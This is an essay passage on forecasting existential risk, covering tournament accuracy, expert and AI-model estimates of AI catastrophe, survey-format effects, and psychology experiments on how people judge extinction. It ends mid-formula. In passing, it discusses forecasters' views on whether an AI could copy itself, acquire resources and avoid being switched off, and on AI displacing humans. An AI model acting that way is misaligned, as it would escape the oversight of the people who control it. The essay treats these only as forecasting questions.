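By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

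Progress in AI surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
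| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The combined weight of the four results is probably closer to that of a single question, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that assumes the results are independent, and anything that speeds up AI in general makes all four more likely. On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

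The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but they found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. So nobody can defend an extinction risk of either 1% or 6% by saying that the most accurate people in the tournament believed it.

This null result is evidence against a strong link between short-term skill and beliefs about risk, but it is too weak to rule out a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from zero. Luck also affected the scores, because there were only 38 questions and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear in the data as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, about the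 smallest correlation the study could detect.

The 38 questions had little to do with what the groups disagree about, such as whether people could control an AI system more capable than themselves. The results therefore can't show which group's estimate is closer to the truth, and they aren't evidence for the average of the two either.

AI has reached some abilities much earlier than forecasters expected, which could raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk. People who think that faster progress leaves less time for safety work should now be more worried. But anyone who had expected those abilities to be dangerous should be somewhat reassured, because they have not caused a catastrophe.

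### Estimates from 2026

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so by less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which forecasters also underestimated progress. By its second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

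Automated forecasters have the same problem. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that humans and AI systems both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, during 2026. AI has since solved one. A good record on elections and economic data evidently does not guarantee good forecasts of AI, let alone of extinction.

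The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Respondents also estimated the chance of a far smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave this a 70% chance and experts 62%, so superforecasters don't give low answers to every question about AI harm.

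The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also presents estimates from four AI models. Their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% from the human experts. The individual models ranged from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to know what these estimates add, because the models have almost certainly learned from texts that discuss human estimates of the same risk, so their estimates are not fully independent of the human ones.

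Headlines about such numbers often depend on the definition of catastrophe. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an AI-caused catastrophe only a 0.3% chance by 2030. Both groups could be right, because the Queensland definition included financial losses above $100 billion, while the Institute's required the deaths of more than 800 million people.

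### One question, two answers

Even with a fixed definition, people can give very different answers when the format changes. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

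titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, and thinks that either format could be responsible. The lightning example and the "1 in X" form may bring lotteries to mind. But in everyday life people mostly use percentages for chances between 1% and 99%, so a question about percentages may discourage them from giving anything smaller. Because the survey changed the examples and the form together, it can't separate their effects.

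Both answers look strange in a rough comparison with other mammals. Based on the fossil record, a typical mammal species has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying out each year, or about 1 in 6,400 over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If 5% is right, humans are at least 320 times as likely to die out as such a species. If 1 in 15 million is right and the fossil rate is near its upper limit, humans are about 2,300 times less likely to die out, despite nuclear weapons. Modern technology could justify an estimate far above or far below the fossil rate, but hardly both.

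An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, since many experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% for AI extinction by a factor of only 1,000, the estimate would be 1 in 33,000. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the research, said that nobody yet knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the published figures could be too high or too low.

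Some surveys can't record how low an estimate is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gave people at a Harvard event seven ranges to choose from, and the lowest was "Under 5%". The tournament's median AI expert and someone who put the risk at one in a billion would have ticked the same box. An analyst who replaced each range with its midpoint would record both estimates as 2.5%.

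### What two opposed groups still disputed

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

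Existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that would last at least a million years. The concerned group's median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

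Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work.

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included very low human well-being. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, though the broader set of outcomes may account for some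 of the agreement.

Sceptics based these forecasts on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Both comparisons are reasonable, and neither group could show that the other's was the wrong one to use.

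The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for one typical pair. Karger said in the interview that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which would still be far below the other group's estimate.

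By Bayes' rule, moving a person from 0.12% to 20% takes evidence that favours the higher estimate by about 208 to one. Five independent pieces of evidence that each favoured it by three to one would be enough, but the groups found few questions that could provide such evidence by 2030.

### The argument against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, argue from this kind of disagreement that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They worry that governments may restrict what people do based on a number that no one can justify to those affected, such as companies that benefit from openly released AI models. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research.

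They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Deciding which cases are similar enough is hard, and for car insurance a different choice might change the answer by 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction through AI to the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

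A well-tested theory could support an estimate without similar cases, as it does for large asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids, and note that they don't address loss of control.

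That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster could defend with a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at ordinary questions may not carry over, just as skill at predicting elections would not make someone credible about an alien landing. They add that it is hard to tell from scores whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks. In their example, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% confident of seeing that the first forecaster is better.

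Those figures make the problem look worse than it is, because they come from comparing overall scores. A more direct test would use only the events to which the second forecaster gave 1%. The true probabilities of these events average 0.5%, so about eight in 1,600 would happen instead of the 16 that a 1% forecast implies. That gap would already be fairly good evidence of exaggeration. The first objection still holds, though, because a forecaster who passed the test on 1,600 ordinary rare events might still be wrong about AI.

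Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to think published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. Forecasters may also learn to err high because of the logarithmic rule's infinite penalty, though for extinction itself the incentive is to err low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that other biases could make estimates too low, but they leave those aside because, they argue, people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

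### What follows from unreliable numbers

The first reader to comment on the essay asked whether uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident in that conclusion. They promised to argue for it separately, and there may be good reasons to accept it, but the unreliability of forecasts doesn't support it.

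Assigning the burden of proof to one side doesn't provide the missing evidence either. A court acquits a defendant when the prosecution fails to prove its case, without finding that the defendant is probably innocent. Similarly, a government may decide that it lacks justification to restrict AI and still think the danger could be considerable.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make estimates, such as "negligible", which readers will interpret in different ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, and they needed a number to explain why the word was misleading.

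Numbers also let other people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge cyberattack by AI, and says that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in 1,000. These beliefs contradict one another, because the possibility of an attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had called the risk "tiny" and the attack "worrying".

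Changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before it began. This rise was more useful than the newspapers, where readers could find confident predictions of either outcome. But the forecasters were reacting to troop movements and diplomacy, and people know from many earlier cases how these relate to war. It is less clear which news should change an estimate of extinction risk, and by how much.

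Another commenter raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. Before deciding whether to deflect asteroids, a government needs to know the risk if nobody does so. There is no obvious way to define a similar baseline for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A person who gives a low probability may think that AI is harmless, which is a reason to do less, or that people will work hard to make it safe, which is not.

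### How confidence goes wrong

The 95% confidence intervals around the tournament's medians measure how much each median might have changed if the organisers had recruited other people of the same kind. These intervals were narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones, which can make a figure such as 0.38% look even more like a measurement. But if everyone in a group shared the same mistake, the interval would be very narrow and the estimate would still be wrong.

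Real data can produce false precision too. In titotal's example, the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks follow a neat curve, and extending it gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will cause human extinction within 50 years. But the death tolls span about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer at least 1,000 times smaller.

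Agreement between estimates can mislead when people have taken their numbers from one another. titotal imagines a prominent thinker suggesting 5% for a new threat and others adjusting their estimates towards it until 5% seems the moderate view. If ten analysts each had independent evidence that favoured a higher risk by two to one, their combined evidence would favour it by 1,024 to one. If nine had copied the tenth, the combined evidence would still favour it by only two to one. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Deferring to informed people is often sensible, but an observer has to find out how many of them looked at the evidence.

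Some people treat an unproven danger as if its probability were close to zero. They may reason that a catastrophe requires many doubtful steps. The statistician Nate Silver reasoned this way in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He counted six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. This would be right if the stages were independent. Suppose instead that a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is still 50%, but the chance of surviving all six is about 27%. Arguments about AI have the same structure, since if people fail to control one powerful system, they would probably also struggle to control the next.

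The opposite mistake is to turn ignorance into a substantial probability. In titotal's example, Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, so he says 5%. Geologists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000, roughly 700 times lower. Ed can discover his mistake by looking up their estimate, but there is no established figure for the risk of extinction from AI.

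Still, a person in Ed's position can find part of the error without seeing any outcomes. If he gave a 5% chance to each of 30 independent dangers he knows nothing about, his estimates would imply a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) that at least one of them happens. Most people would reject that total and lower the individual figures. This check works just as well for extinction, so this part of the error isn't specific to existential risk. However, the check doesn't show which of the 30 dangers deserves a high figure, as experience eventually does for ordinary dangers.

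### Choosing without an agreed number

People who need a single number could average the two groups' estimates in the adversarial collaboration. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, which is correct for someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. Averaging the odds geometrically, as some forecasters prefer, gives 1.7%, which suits someone who sees both figures as noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply. Either number leaves out most of what a decision-maker would want to know, including how easily new evidence could change it.

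A range of 0.12% to 20% reflects the disagreement more accurately, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, and it may still be too narrow. Both groups answered in percentages, and nobody has tested how much their answers would have changed if the organisers had asked for odds.

It often helps to start from the decision instead. If a precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L, then the precaution is worth its cost when the probability p satisfies

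p > C / (e × L)

People also disagree about L, but they can at least check which side of the threshold their estimates fall on. Suppose a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05%, and a long pause in AI development only if it is above 5%. Then the group that puts the risk at 0.12% and the group that puts it at 20% should both support the reporting rule. They need to resolve their disagreement only to decide on the pause. One sceptic in the collaboration thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of disaster called for the same response because both were far too high. In this example, that holds for the reporting rule but not for the pause, because 1% is below the pause's 5% threshold.

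The sceptics' 0.12% is only a little above the threshold for the reporting rule, so a modest error could reverse the conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible. Incident reporting is one example, because it would also help with ordinary software failures. The reader who commented on their essay wanted policies to be useful if the risk is high as well. Some measures meet both conditions, but a government that adopted only those would rule out every expensive precaution, which is reasonable if the risk is low but could be disastrous if it is high.

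Governments can also decide in advance what they would do if the evidence changed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Both figures could be badly wrong, but anyone can run the test to see whether a model matches the virologists. An official who doubts the 1.5% can still agree that a match should trigger stricter safeguards, and can prepare them beforehand.

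## How people think about extinction compared with other disasters

People who agree on the probability of extinction may still disagree about how bad it would be, and some may take it less seriously than a much smaller disaster. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that the idea of extinction changes how people think. Psychologists have since tested parts of that claim in experiments.

### Yudkowsky's "separate magisterium"

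The worst disasters in written history killed tens of millions of people. Yudkowsky cites 25 to 50 million deaths in the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 60 million in the Second World War. He believes that people think differently about much larger numbers, such as 500 million, and especially about human extinction. He calls this a "separate magisterium", roughly a realm with its own rules. In this realm, deaths stop seeming bad, and people who would never hurt a child remark that humanity may not deserve to survive. People also make detailed predictions without feeling they need any expertise, and treat a happy or sad ending as a matter of taste.

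His explanation is that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Human extinction would kill the speaker's family, friends and everyone else in their country. The same speaker would be horrified to hear of a plan to destroy Paris, or to learn from a doctor that their child had cancer. But "the end of the world" is a phrase from myths, novels and films, so people respond to it as they would to fiction.

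People's judgments of ordinary risks certainly depend on how the risks are described. In a 1993 study that Yudkowsky cites, researchers asked business students about to travel to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the complete trip. The complete trip includes both flights, so insurance for it can't be worth less than insurance for one of them.

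Yudkowsky describes the separate magisterium as only an anecdotal observation and asks for experiments. Even if he is right, the error would not be specific to existential risk in the strict sense, because it would also apply to a disaster that killed 500 million people and left more than seven billion alive. People might also correct the error without living through a disaster, since a more concrete description may be enough if the problem lies in the description.

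### Scenarios that make good stories

Films and novels may also make dramatic scenarios seem too likely and dull ones too unlikely, an effect Bostrom calls "good-story bias". The bias would arise because people find a future scenario realistic when it is familiar, and few films show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody to replace it.

He would correct for it by raising the probability of boring scenarios and lowering that of dramatic ones. This would shift probability towards existential risks that are hard to turn into a story, and he thinks it might also raise the total probability of existential catastrophe. An increase seems right for someone whose intuitions come from films in which the world is saved at the last moment, but the same correction could lower the total for someone who mostly fears robot armies.

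A story also needs one particular ending, whereas humanity could die out in any of several ways. Yudkowsky says that a list of alternatives makes an unpoetic prophecy. He also reports that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent disasters each had a 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 52%.

Bostrom has no experiment on extinction scenarios to support him, but there is good evidence of a similar bias about ordinary deaths. People in one study wrongly thought that murder killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. A follow-up study of two newspapers found that such errors correlated strongly with the papers' selective reporting (0.85 and 0.89). Health statistics can correct these beliefs, but there are no statistics on how humanity dies out. Good-story bias may therefore be specific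 to existential risk in the weak sense, much like availability, which it closely resembles. Correction for this bias applies only to intuitions, so astronomers have no reason to lower their estimates of asteroid risk just because impacts make popular films.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third would end human history. He predicted that most people would disagree.

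Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction on 2,507 people, who were members of the British and American public and students at Oxford. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and did not specify the kind of catastrophe. They also reduced the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and colleagues counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the second difference.

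They randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. For each version, the table shows the share of participants giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: a catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Animals: it kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
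| Sterilisation: 80% or 100% of people can no longer have children | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder: the plain version, plus a request to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia: if anyone survives, humanity recovers and has a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit's prediction was correct for the plain version. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate deaths, and the first difference contains four times as many deaths as the second. They expected people to feel less strongly about the victims if these were zebras, or if the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. More people did find extinction uniquely bad in both cases, although the increase for sterilisation in the American sample was small enough to be due to chance.

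The reminder was that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but not from losing all of them, which people could mostly have worked out themselves. Yet it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Many people had apparently overlooked the future, though some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert concludes in his blog post about the study that the public's views on this question may be relatively unstable.

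Unlike the reminder, the utopia version gives people new facts. They learn that the future will be extraordinarily good and that recovery is certain, not just possible as in the reminder. Someone who changes their answer because of these facts may be reasoning well both times.

The researchers also recruited 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the utopia version.

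This gives little support to the part of Yudkowsky's claim that says deaths stop seeming bad when people think about extinction. In an earlier survey by the same team, 78% of 183 Americans said that extinction would be bad. Most participants in the plain version gave the first 80% of deaths more weight than the loss of the entire future. That looks more like ordinary thinking about disasters applied to extinction than a different mode of thinking.

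But both catastrophes in the experiment kill billions of people, far more than the 500 million at which Yudkowsky thinks the change has already happened. To detect the change, researchers would have to compare reactions to, say, 50 million deaths, 500 million deaths and extinction. The experiment also put the second question only to people who had given the expected ranking, which excluded 17% of the British participants and 34% of the Oxford students in the plain version. Some of them may have misread the ranking question, but others may have thought extinction would be better than surviving such a catastrophe, which is close to the attitude Yudkowsky describes.

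Schubert and colleagues did not test the claim about expertise. Researchers could test it by asking how much training a person needs to predict a flood, a pandemic or the end of humanity.

### Bad, fairly likely and not the top priority

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024, which asked about their views on extinction and how much priority they give to preventing it. In each of three samples, between 66% and 70% said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad, fewer than 10% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

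A third of participants did not call the end of humanity bad, which is a large minority, especially as most participants pictured a catastrophe with great suffering. This might be a sign of Yudkowsky's separate magisterium, but nobody asked the same people about a disaster that killed 500 million, so we can't tell whether extinction in particular makes them indifferent.

How highly people prioritized reducing the risk of extinction depended heavily on the question. In one American sample, 63% agreed that it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

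Participants typically thought extinction was possible, but not likely enough to deserve the highest priority. The median American put its probability this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. The median probability they said would justify the highest priority was 30% among Americans and 40% among Chinese participants.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, one group first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million. They said how likely that risk would have to be to deserve the highest priority, then answered the same question about extinction. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% in the control group to 9.5%. It made almost no difference to their choices between reducing extinction risk and addressing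 current issues such as healthcare. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk), they averaged 0.64, and the control group averaged 0.54.

In the second experiment, some participants took a 10- to 15-minute course on multiplying the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most passed the practice questions. The course did not change their priorities either, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% in the control group.

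One explanation the researchers offer is that people's priorities are relatively fixed. I doubt this because the two control groups answered differently on the same scale. The first slightly favoured reducing extinction risk (0.54), while the second favoured current issues (−0.68). That gap is much larger than the effect of either intervention, even though both groups were Americans recruited within a few months of each other. The preceding questions may have influenced their answers.

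A person who calls extinction terrible and fairly likely, then ranks it below law and order, may be mentally separating it from their other concerns. Or they may think that people suffering now should come first. To show that people treat extinction differently from other remote dangers, researchers would have to compare it with catastrophes that leave survivors, as Coleman and colleagues recommend.

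Estimates of the risk can change quickly, at least among people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. The newcomers may have learned something, or they may have responded to a compelling story. There was no second group that heard an equally good sceptical talk, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

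### Warnings that sound like prophecy

Many religions have predicted that the present world will be destroyed and a perfect one will replace it. The sociologist James Hughes calls this expectation millennialism in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Hughes finds it in Christianity and Buddhism, but also in revolutionary Marxism and the hope that people will soon upload their minds into computers. He warns of four tendencies that come with it: excessive optimism, excessive pessimism, fatalism, and the belief that one person or group has a unique role in saving the world. He thinks all four lead people to underestimate what ordinary politics can achieve.

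Someone who recognises this pattern may dismiss any warning that fits it, but a true warning about the end of humanity would fit it too, because it would also describe a terrible danger and call for urgent action. Suppose that 90% of false warnings and 80% of true ones sound like prophecy. A person who gave a warning a 10% chance of being true should lower that estimate only to about 9% after noticing the resemblance.

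The resemblance between extinction warnings and religious prophecies is often superficial. In most prophecies the righteous survive to enjoy a better world, and even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok a few gods and humans are left to start again. A warning that an engineered virus could kill everybody offers believers no such reward. Hughes writes that the idea of an end with nothing afterwards became popular only in more secular times.

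The opposite error is to accept a warning because the ending it predicts is attractive. An apocalypse can give meaning to a confusing period of history, punish the wicked and make the believer important. Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans for *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) and found that about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, those who thought the end was near and humans were causing it saw greater global risks and supported more extreme action. Those who thought divine forces controlled it were less likely to support prevention.

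The first result is hardly surprising, since people who think humanity is about to destroy the world already believe the risks are great. The second looks like the fatalism Hughes describes. Both results are correlations, so they do not show that the beliefs caused the attitudes.

There is also some evidence that people find an ending easier to accept if they expect something good to follow. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. *Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting* (Levesque, 2016) reports a similar result from five earlier studies. But accepting an outcome is not the same as thinking it likely. Hughes repeats the technology writer Kevin Kelly's observation that people who predict electronic immortality usually expect it within their own lifetimes, which would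 be better evidence that wishes affect forecasts. Yudkowsky suggests that wishes can also work against belief in doom, because people find extinction so unpleasant that they search for reasons why it will not happen.

Hughes does not want people to suppress apocalyptic feelings entirely, because these feelings can push reluctant institutions to act. But they can also lead institutions to focus on the wrong risks. He argues that fear of bioterrorism led the US government to neglect natural epidemics, which were more likely and potentially deadlier.

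### Naming a bias does not refute a claim

Calling a belief "apocalyptic" doesn't show whether it is true. Yudkowsky warns that any true but uncomfortable idea "will seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". A critic could be right that a novel about an asteroid strike is naive and a symptom of its author's anxieties, but finding out how often asteroids hit Earth requires studying astronomy and the historical record.

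He therefore advises critics to identify the factual errors first. If there are none, the psychology hardly matters. Some accusations of bias help to find factual errors. A critic who suspects the conjunction fallacy has to list the details that make a scenario less probable, and others can then check each one. An accusation of millennialism gives them nothing comparable to check.

Hughes largely agrees. He considers the widespread fear during the Cuban missile crisis entirely warranted, and he accepts that even fatalism is sometimes correct, because humanity would be powerless against some cosmic events. *A detailed critique of one section*, a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, argues that people's emotions about a risk have no bearing on whether it is real, but matter a great deal to anyone trying to get people to act on it.

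The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's diagnosis. Someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause extinction may have a good argument, and telling them they have entered a separate magisterium does not answer it.

### Mistakes and moral views

People who don't find extinction uniquely bad have not necessarily made a mistake. Let D be the badness of everyone alive dying, V the value of the future that extinction would destroy, and r the probability that humanity recovers after losing 80% of its members. If each death is equally bad and a failure to recover would destroy the whole of V, then

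difference between no catastrophe and 80% = 0.8D + (1 − r)V

difference between 80% and 100% = 0.2D + rV

The second difference is greater only if (2r − 1)V > 0.6D. If recovery is 90% likely, V has to be more than three quarters of D. If recovery is less than 50% likely, the first difference is greater however valuable the future is. So someone who cares deeply about future generations could give the same answer as most of the public if they doubt that civilisation would recover.

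The value of r is a question of fact, and people can get it wrong. V depends on how long and how good the future would be, which is also a question of fact, and on whether creating happy people makes the world better, which is a moral question. In the first survey by Schubert and colleagues, the average answer to that moral question was close to the midpoint of the scale. A fully informed person who thinks that only harm to people alive today matters would still set V at zero and choose the first difference. Parfit would have disagreed, but no outcome could show which of them was right.

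A judgement about badness can still be a mistake by a person's own standards if they value the future but forgot to consider it. The effect of the reminder in the experiment suggests that many people had forgotten. As with scope neglect, people can correct this error by thinking, without waiting for a disaster. But about half of the British participants and 61% of the American ones still chose the first difference after the reminder, so forgetfulness is a poor explanation for most of those answers.

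Someone who says that humanity may not deserve to survive could be expressing a sincere moral view. Bostrom acknowledges that in classifying extinction as a disaster, he assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. But the remark is harder to defend if the person making it would rescue any particular child and cannot explain why the deaths of all children would matter less.

*Democratising Risk* calls on people who study existential risk to be open about their moral and empirical assumptions. The experiments give them good reason to, because people whose main cause was reducing existential risk answered the plain question very differently from the public. A researcher who complains that the public underrates extinction may mean that people misjudge its probability, or only that they care less about future generations than the researcher does.

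## Mistakes in calculating the value of reducing existential risk

Even people who value future generations equally can disagree about how much good a precaution against extinction would do. In 2013 Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such figures are often far too high. He says people confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in one century, ignore the dangers a precaution leaves in place, and assume the population will be as large as resources allow.

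### What a safer century is worth

Thorstad starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Suppose that each century of human life has the same value v, and that the risk of extinction r is the same in every century. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving the first century, (1 − r)² of surviving the first two, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

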